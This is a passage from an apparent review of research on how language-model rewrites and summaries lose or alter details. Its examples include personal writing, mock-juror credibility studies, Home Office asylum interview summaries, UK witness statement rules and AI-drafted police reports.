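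The main results don't compare all 55 people with access against all 45 without it, as a randomised comparison would. That difference would probably be smaller. If we again assume that 30 percent of the control essays were neutral, and that light users matched the control group, about 40 percent of essays in the whole group with access would be neutral. Chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap between groups of this size. The result for voice is easier to believe as an effect of the model, since people who hand over most of the writing have an obvious reason to find the text less like their own.

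The trial also points to a kind of loss that experiments on rewriting can't detect. Its participants started with a question and had no finished account for the model to rewrite. If the woman in the flood example asked a model to write a statement and told it only the date and her address, the statement would omit the sewing machine because she never mentioned it. Detail recall could not measure this loss because there would be no source to compare with the statement.

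### Editing a draft back into one's own style

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can make a model's draft sound like their own writing. Each of the 81 participants chose six kinds of text in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, an apology or a eulogy. For each text, they first noted details to include, which the researchers asked them to invent for privacy. They wrote two randomly chosen texts unaided. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited to reflect their own style.

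The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. They first tested it on the unaided texts, where it matched a text to the same person's other text among 81 candidates 45 percent of the time, against about 1 percent by chance.

On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance rating, editing raised the drafts' average similarity to the participants' own unaided writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. They varied more than the model's drafts but less than the unaided texts. A typical edited draft was closer in style to other people's edited drafts than to its own editor's unaided writing.

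These figures may understate what the participants achieved, because each person's edited texts were compared with only two texts, both written for different tasks. Someone may well write an apology differently from a wedding vow.

Participants made contractions five times as frequent as in the drafts, but they removed only 23 percent of the 254 em dashes. They rarely removed some lesser-known signs of model writing. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants removed each only twice.

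Some edits made the text more specific. In an apology for shouting at a friend in an Italian restaurant, one participant changed "I regret causing you pain" to regret for upsetting her and causing "a bit of a scene in the restaurant". Other edits made the text more conventional. One participant replaced "quick wit" and "curiosity" with "love" in a set of wedding vows, and another added "She will forever be a part of our lives" to a text. The model may have invented the quick wit, in which case removing it was a correction. But people can choose a generic phrase because it feels right to them, so the model isn't always the source of generic phrases in an edited text.

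Mistakes can also be part of a person's style. One participant never put a space after a comma when writing unaided. This participant added two sentences to a draft, again leaving out the spaces and making a typing error, which raised the draft's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the apparent errors, the similarity fell to 0.70. A model that only tidies punctuation can therefore remove some of what identifies a writer, even if it keeps every fact.

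### What the writers noticed

The participants didn't seem to notice what remained of the model's style. On average, they rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their personal style. Their ratings of the drafts and the edited versions correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured similarity to their own writing.

Either the participants overlooked the traces or the embedding model measured features that don't matter to them. In *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (University of Maryland, 2026), Baumler warns researchers not to imply that a model "knows what you sound like better than you do". One of the study's tests supports this caution. The researchers had planned to check whether people from marginalised groups need to edit more before a draft sounds like them. One embedding model rated the drafts as closer to the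 unaided style of white participants, while another gave the opposite result. The groups had only 10 and 23 people.

The heavy users in the essay trial did notice a loss of voice, perhaps because they had written much less of their text. Baumler and colleagues' participants supplied the details and had to spend at least two minutes on each draft, which may be enough to make a text feel like one's own. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft unchanged. The drafts' lack of originality mattered more to those who preferred to write alone than the drafts' originality did to the others.

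### Asking a witness to approve a draft

An office that takes statements might have a model write the draft and ask the witness to approve it. Baumler and colleagues' results give several reasons not to rely on approval alone. Applying these results to testimony is an inference, because the participants weren't witnesses and had invented the details in letters they would never send.

A witness may feel that a draft sounds like them even when much of its style comes from the model. Their approval would then show that they accept the text, but not that they would have put it that way. A witness may also edit less than the participants did, since someone filling in an official form may not think style matters at all. On tasks where participants rated personal style as less than maximally important, their edits reduced the similarity to model-written text by only about half as much as on tasks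 where they gave it the highest rating.

Of the 100 people recruited, the researchers excluded 19 who either never changed a draft or didn't finish the study. Witnesses who would sign the first version they were shown resemble the excluded people more than the 81 who remained.

Asking people to approve a draft probably catches false details better than missing ones. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31 percent of the drafts, and one changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Such errors are visible on the page, but if a draft leaves out the eleven payments on the sewing machine, the woman has to remember them to notice that they are gone. Asking her "Is this correct?" is a poor way to find such omissions. It would be better to show her the draft beside her original words, with the omitted details marked, and ask which she wants back.

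### Whether detail makes a witness more believable

Lost details could also affect whether people believe a witness. Brad Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two experiments that he and fellow psychologist Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. In the second, college students read a summary of a criminal case in which one eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence eyewitness said it was someone else. In one version, the defence witness said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in the other, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The vague version generalises the specific one, much like turning the sewing machine into "some family belongings".

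The prosecution witness mentioned only "a few store items". In some versions, a lawyer asked her whether she remembered what they were, and she said she didn't. In those versions, 47 percent of the mock jurors voted guilty when the defence witness was vague, compared with 6 percent when the defence witness was specific. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the defence witness's extra detail had no significant effect on the verdicts.

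According to Bell, the mock jurors treated memory for the sweets and the drink as a sign of memory for the culprit's face. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) found that detail affected judgements in a civil case about a road accident and in a criminal case about robbery and murder. Some participants said they had inferred that the more detailed witness had a better memory.

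*Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* is especially relevant to typical substitution because it tested typical and atypical details separately. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) first had 50 students list or rate typical convenience-store purchases. They then gave 283 students a summary of a robbery trial with two conflicting eyewitnesses, whose testimony included a typical detail, an atypical detail or none. Either kind of detail improved the mock jurors' opinion of a witness when the opposing witness gave none.

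If this holds for rewritten testimony, typical substitution may be hard to detect from readers' reactions. A statement that the woman carried the photographs upstairs first is false, but readers might find it as convincing as the true one about the sewing machine. A vague statement about belongings might make her seem less credible, at least beside a more specific witness. This harm might be smaller if an office condensed everyone's statements in the same way rather than only some of them.

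Detail does not always have this effect. Bell also reports four 1994 studies, done with another colleague, in which minor details had no significant effect on judgements of honesty. The mock jurors in the testimony experiments read short summaries, in which a single detail may stand out more than it would in a real trial.

Readers are sometimes wrong to trust a detailed witness more. Bell cites a 1981 study in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than people who misidentified the culprit. A rewrite that removes a trivial detail might therefore occasionally protect readers from a misleading cue, but it also removes something they could check, such as a shop's record of eleven unpaid instalments.

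### Unusual details as signs of a genuine account

Some forensic psychologists look for odd details. In criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), a trained assessor checks a statement for 19 features that are supposed to be more common in accounts of real experience than in invented ones. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* traces the method to work on child witnesses in Sweden and Germany since the 1960s, and says it is common practice in German courts. The reasoning, according to the review *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, is that people describing a real event can draw on richer memories than people making one up.

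The list includes unusual details, superfluous details, reported conversation and admissions of not remembering. The first three fit the flood account. The goat on the stairs is unusual, "No saucepans" is reported speech, and an assessor might well call either of them superfluous. The model's rewrite in the measurement example kept the goat but dropped the boatman's words. An assessor who saw only the rewrite would find fewer signs that the woman had been there, although this method doesn't treat a missing feature as evidence of lying.

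Fairly good evidence shows that criteria-based content analysis, as a whole, can tell real accounts from invented ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) included only field studies with strict evidence about which accounts were true. The differences between true and false accounts were much larger for individual criteria than for most other cues to deception. They were similar for allegations of child sexual abuse and for other personal experiences, which makes the method more relevant to testimony in general.

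Other reviews are less certain about the size of the effect. *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment*, a thesis, reanalysed 71 studies of CBCA and a related method after simulations had shown that the statistics in an earlier analysis could produce false positives when the set of studies was biased. The estimated effect ranged from none to large, depending on the correction for bias. Based on the strengths and weaknesses of each correction, the thesis concludes that the true effect is moderate to large.

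The evidence on unusual details alone is mixed. *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* reanalysed 53 true statements and 42 from perjury cases. Of the criteria tested individually, only the overall level of detail and extraordinary details clearly separated the two groups. But extraordinary details were not common, and the paper warns against relying on any single criterion.

*Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* compared 62 statements that experts had judged credible with 34 that they had not.

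| Feature | Credible statements | Non-credible statements | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of details | 88.7% | 52.9% | Yes |
| Reported conversation | 64.5% | 35.5% | Yes |
| Account of the child's own state of mind | 51.6% | 23.5% | Yes |
| Unusual details | 24.2% | 14.7% | No |
| Superfluous details | 29.0% | 23.5% | No |

The study is too small to rule out a real difference in unusual details. It also shows what the experts believed, which may not match what happened. Their judgements may have depended on the same features. Still, the study suggests that losing reported speech could matter to an assessor at least as much as losing an unusual detail.

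Rewriting could also make a statement look more genuine. An assessor might count an invented feeling, such as the inner shift that Claude added to one of van Nuenen's narratives, as an account of the narrator's state of mind. A model could remove true signs of experience and add false ones without changing the total, so assessors should work from the witness's original words.

### Clearer prose and second-language writers

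In the courtroom experiments, researchers changed only a detail or two of the testimony. A model's rewrite also changes the grammar, order and tone, and readers may welcome those changes. Better organisation could make a confused account easier to believe even after it has lost some details. Similarly, rewriting patients' accounts improved models' answers even though the rewrites lost facts.

Readers may also react to signs that a model wrote the text. Baumler and colleagues cite research showing that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at recognising model-written text. They leave open how the intended readers of their participants' letters would have reacted. A friend who knew the writer well might notice the model's phrases that the writer had missed, but an official who had never met the writer would have nothing to compare the text with.

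The balance could be different for people writing in a second language. Neither writing experiment tested this, since Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers and Baumler and colleagues required fluent English. The participants' unaided writing was therefore a reasonable standard for what they could express. Someone with limited English may already have left the eleven payments out of the unaided version because they didn't know the word "instalment". A model working from an account in the writer's first language might preserve more detail in English than the writer could alone. A fair test would compare both English versions with that account.

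## Reports from institutions that take testimony

Universities, immigration offices, courts and police forces turn what people tell them into shorter or tidier documents, and some now use language models to do it. The available evidence mostly concerns accuracy, time saved and rules for staff, and hardly any of it includes counts of lost details. But it does show who holds the original account, who reads the rewrite, and whether anyone can compare the two.

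### A request for themes

Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, pasted excerpts from two published studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and gave it the prompt "Summarize the key themes across these excerpts." Frankowska-Takhari's May 2026 post about the exercise on *The Scholarly Kitchen*, a blog about academic publishing, sets three quotations from the academics beside lines from the summary.

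| What the academic said | What Copilot wrote |
|---|---|
| "I was kicked out of my doctoral program when I was diagnosed with schizophrenia." | "experiences of identity disruption and emotional strain" |
| "It's very much you're on your own." | "administrative barriers and the burden of self-advocacy" |
| "it presumes that you're able to put in a 60-hour week" | "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility" |

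Frankowska-Takhari found nothing factually incorrect in the summary. She calls the effect "moral compression", meaning that the themes survive while the anger and the criticism of institutions fade. The first line of the summary omits the expulsion, the doctoral programme and the diagnosis. The second is vague and arguably inaccurate, because that academic had expected to find a system in place and found none, which is not the same as meeting an administrative barrier. The third omits the number of hours and the complaint that universities assume everyone can work them.

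However, the pairing is Frankowska-Takhari's own. Copilot summarised all the excerpts together, so the line about identity may reflect somebody else's words. Copilot was also asked for themes, which are general statements that cover several people, so a good answer would probably not mention one student's diagnosis. A researcher sorting the same excerpts by hand might also have written "emotional strain".

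A single exercise without a control can show that this kind of loss happens, but not how often, or whether a person would have done better. The exercise would have been more informative if a few researchers had written their own themes at the same length and Copilot had also condensed each academic's account separately. If Copilot had still replaced the expulsion with "identity disruption" when summarizing that one account, the request for themes could not have been the cause.

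Frankowska-Takhari also argues that models favour what recurs, so they leave out rare experiences even when those are severe. The exercise can't test this, because asking for themes "across these excerpts" is asking for what recurs. The concern is still reasonable, since one expulsion may matter more than ten complaints about paperwork. Anyone can check these lines because the quotations are in print, but a university manager who received only the summary would have little reason to look them up.

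### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interviews people who claim asylum about what happened to them and why they are afraid to return. The official guide *Claim asylum in the UK* tells claimants to mention everything they want the caseworker to consider, because leaving something out "can count against" them. Transcripts can therefore run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that uses a language model to condense them.

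The trial ran for two periods of eight weeks in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The users logged 334 cases and the comparison groups 95. On average, users took 23 minutes less to review a transcript, a 32 percent reduction, which implies about 49 minutes with the summary and 72 without. The saving is a rough estimate because participants recorded the data themselves and the Home Office chose the two offices because they were available.

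Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9 percent for being inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation gives no separate figures for the two faults and no threshold for how important a missing fact had to be, so nobody can derive an omission rate from the 9 percent.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from the trial and found their quality similar with and without the tool. But it had already withdrawn the summaries its specialists thought were worst, so the result doesn't show how those summaries would affect caseworkers' decisions.

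In a survey of caseworkers after the first period, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in its contents. Only 26 people replied, so the 23 percent is about six people.

### What counts as a failed summary

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Most public information about its use since then comes from the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against the tool and wants it suspended, but many of its figures come from the Home Office. The group reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so results for newer models might differ.

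The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the results of checks that Home Office specialists made between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation of what made a summary fail. The table compares these checks with those in the trial.

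| | Trial, 2024 | In use, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| What happened next | Specialists removed them before use | Failed or flagged summaries went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed |

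The failure rates of 9 percent in the trial and 22 percent in use aren't directly comparable, because the grounds for failure changed. The Open Rights Group treats the rise as a sign that the tool performs worse in use, which may be true. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate in use would probably be about 17 to 28 percent. The group estimates that the 203 were about 0.3 percent of all summaries, assuming one for each of roughly 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many the tool produced.

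For lost detail, the reasons a summary can fail matter more than how often summaries fail. Illingworth reports that the marking form has five criteria. One is relevance, which specialists score by checking whether a summary has left out the most important facts of the interview. A low relevance score can't by itself make a summary fail.

A specialist could still fail a summary with a large gap by judging it not useful, but a small gap is much less likely to lead to that judgment. Suppose a claimant explains that he escaped through the back window "because my brother had painted the front door that afternoon and it stuck". A summary that says only that he escaped through a window is consistent with the interview and useful for getting to know the case. Its relevance score might not change either, because few people would list wet paint among the most important facts of a claim. But the paint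 explains why he used the window, and a caseworker who knew about it could ask a question that might help confirm or undermine the account.

### Who sees the transcript and who sees the summary

Asylum claimants can check the original record, since they receive copies of the interview record and the audio recording (*Claim asylum in the UK*). The Home Office invites them to make any clarifications, a minister said in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Eagle, 2025). Home Office guidance for interviewers has dropped its former exceptions to audio recording.

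The written record may be a condensed version of what the claimant said. *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a pilot study from the University of Birmingham, reports that the transcript is sometimes only the caseworker's notes. If the caseworker left out a detail such as wet paint, the model didn't cause the omission, and only the recording would show that the claimant mentioned it.

Illingworth reports that claimants don't see the model's summary, and the Open Rights Group found that officials don't tell claimants when they use one. The man who escaped through the window would probably notice that his reason was missing, but he has only the transcript, and the caseworker, who has both texts, may not know what to look for. According to a legal opinion that the group commissioned, the Home Office may be breaching data protection law if claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries of their personal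 data.

In another written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister then responsible said that caseworkers must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. This requirement is the Home Office's main safeguard. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record.

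This objection is serious, but there are less troubling explanations. The Home Office describes the tool partly as a way to become familiar with a case again, and some caseworkers said they used the summary as a refresher, so the time saved could come from a second reading rather than the first. People may also read a long transcript faster when they already know roughly what it contains. The evaluation doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but logging which pages caseworkers opened, and when, would help.

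The summaries also lack references to the transcript. The designers left them out of the trial to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said that this limited the time they saved. References would make false statements easier to find, because the caseworker could go straight to the relevant passage. They would help less with omissions, since an omitted detail has no sentence in the summary to which a reference could be attached. But the software could also use the references to grey out every passage that the summary drew on. The caseworker would then see which parts of the interview the summary had not used, possibly including the painted door.

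### Witness statements in the witness's own words

English civil courts already treated rewriting by lawyers as a risk to testimony before language models became a concern. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, describes the courts' rules in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). A witness statement must be in the witness's own words if practicable, but a lawyer usually interviews the witness and writes the statement. The Business and Property Courts have stricter rules meant to stop lawyers from shaping evidence, for instance by asking leading questions.

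One of the stricter rules resembles a faithfulness check. A lawyer may draft the statement, but its content should come from the interview notes and "should not go beyond" them. This rule alone would exclude fabrication but allow generalisation, such as changing the eleven payments on the sewing machine to "she was still paying for it". The requirement to use the witness's own words helps keep the number in the statement.

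In its February consultation, the Council proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI to generate the content of a trial statement. The proposed wording covered "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". These terms are unusually close to the kinds of loss researchers find in rewrites. "Embellishing" describes adding an invented feeling, and "diluting" could cover changing eleven payments to "still paying".

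The Council's final report, published in October 2026, uses broader language. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The working group said it cared about the result rather than the tool, and it aimed to ensure that the evidence is in the witness's own words.

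These are recommendations, and the committee that writes the court rules still has to draft them. The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* notes that respondents to the consultation worried that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". "Influence" is hard to define, and lawyers fear it could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. It is also unclear whether the word covers omissions. A tool that drops the eleven payments changes the substance of the evidence, even if every remaining word is the witness's own.

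The consultation paper's position on grammar is also hard to interpret. It classes tools that only correct spelling or grammar as administrative and would not require a declaration for them, but elsewhere it suggests that using AI to improve the grammar of a trial statement, or to express the evidence better, would go beyond what the stricter rules permit. The student essay in which a grammar edit reversed the writer's reason shows why the distinction matters. A witness using a spelling checker that marks one word at a time can decide on each change, whereas a model asked to fix the grammar returns a complete new text.

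A declaration, like approval of a draft, is reliable only if the person who signs it has noticed what the tool did. A witness who missed a change could honestly but wrongly declare that the tool did not influence the substance.

Comparing the statement with the interview would be a stronger check, but there may be no record of the interview. The Council says that unless lawyers have to keep notes or audio of it, statements prepared with AI could be misleading. If they keep neither, the witness can check the statement only against memory. The judge and the other side can question the witness about the statement, but they are unlikely to ask about a detail it leaves out, such as a sewing machine.

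Requiring lawyers to keep a recording would therefore do more to reveal lost details than defining "influence" more precisely. A private conversation between a lawyer and a witness may contain things that neither wants the other side to hear, so the recording could stay with the lawyer unless a judge had a reason to ask for it.

### Police reports with blanks to fill in

Some American police officers write their reports with Draft One, an Axon product. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, it uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft the report from the officer's body camera audio. Because the tool uses only the dialogue and not the video, it has no information about what the officer saw, smelled or thought unless somebody said it aloud.

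Draft One leaves marked blanks for the officer to fill in. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample report about a speeding driver who received a warning. One blank is for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". Others are for any safety advice given to the driver and for anything that happened after the recording ended.

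The first of these blanks is for the officer's stated reason, which is among the details that rewrites lose most easily. A model that wrote a smooth ending instead of leaving a blank would either omit the reason or invent one. A visible blank makes both less likely because it shows the officer that something is missing and where to add it.

Axon requires officers to edit every blank in a draft, but Police Magazine explains that they can do so by deleting the placeholder instead of adding information. A hurried officer can therefore clear a report of placeholders in seconds without supplying any detail. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) doubts that officers will always review drafts carefully and asks how many errors will get through. Axon's default settings restrict the tool to minor incidents without arrests, which limits the harm a poor report can do.

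The blanks also cover only the gaps that the software can predict. In the same passage of the sample report, the driver "expressed appreciation for the warning" and promised to obey the speed limit in future. The draft doesn't quote the driver and has no blank for the driver's exact words. If a real driver said, "I was watching the fuel gauge, it's been stuck since Tuesday," a model could reduce this to an apology, with no sign that the driver had given an explanation.

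A police department can find such a loss by comparing the draft with the recording, as long as it still has the recording. If the final report omits the fuel gauge, the department also needs the first draft to tell whether the model left it out or the officer cut it.

The EFF concluded in July 2025 that no one, not even a police chief, could meaningfully audit the use of Draft One. Axon's undated *Draft One User Guide* lists a report on the retention of original AI-generated drafts. This suggests that departments can now keep those drafts, or at least check whether they do. A driver who wanted to see one would still need the department to agree to release it.

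### Removing detail on purpose

Losing specific detail is sometimes the aim. A researcher who publishes interviews may need to hide who the speakers are, and unusual details, which weigh most in the measure of lost detail, are often the ones that identify them. If the details of the flood account are independent, those weights imply that about one comparable account in 64 (2⁶) would contain all six common ones, but only about one in 17 million (2²⁴) would contain all four rare ones. Anyone who already knew those four facts could identify the woman from her account, even without her name.

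Good anonymisation should therefore lower weighted recall, and an evaluator who treated every low score as a failure would penalise editors for protecting people. But a detail can be rare without identifying anyone. The neighbours would recognise the goat and the shop might recognise the eleven payments, while perhaps only the boatman would remember "No saucepans". An editor who considers who might read the account can often keep more detail than one who removes everything unusual.

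A general-purpose rewrite is a poor substitute for this work. In the printed samples of full-length rewriting, models kept names and numbers better than reasons and feelings. Anonymisation usually needs the opposite, since a name or an exact date is often easy to trace, while the reason someone acted may reveal little about who they are. The academic's sentence about the doctoral programme doesn't name the university or the speaker, but it still makes clear what happened. Replacing it with "identity disruption" would lose too much detail for a little more privacy.

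Short standard records also have advantages. The Home Office built its tool because caseworkers had too much to read, and an overloaded reader, like a model, can miss the painted door on page 37 of a transcript. A fixed layout lets caseworkers find the same information in the same place in every file, and makes an empty field easy to notice. A summary that omits the paint may be more useful for getting to know a case or deciding which file to open first. Rewritten case notes similarly helped the models in Singh and colleagues' medical experiment.

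The short record causes problems when people use it for a purpose that needs the missing details. A caseworker deciding whether to believe the claimant might assume the claimant was vague, when the summary had left out the details, and trust the claimant less as a result, as some of the mock jurors did.

If a rewrite replaces a shop's name with "a shop", the reader will probably assume that the speaker didn't remember or didn't care which one it was. A note in the published interview, such as "name of shop removed", prevents that mistake. The reader then knows that the speaker named the shop and that someone took the name out. The reader can ask whoever holds the original for it, and that person can decide whether the reason for removing it still applies.

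Marking every cut isn't practical in a one-page summary of a 50-page interview, because most of the interview is gone. Frankowska-Takhari recommends that writing tools at least make summarisation visible, so that people know they are reading a reduced version. A general label is better than nothing, but readers can't tell from it whether the summary dropped three greetings or the reason for an escape. A more useful label would state the rule the summary followed, for example "covers dates, places and threats; leaves out explanations of how the claimant travelled". A caseworker who needed to understand the escape would then know to open the transcript.
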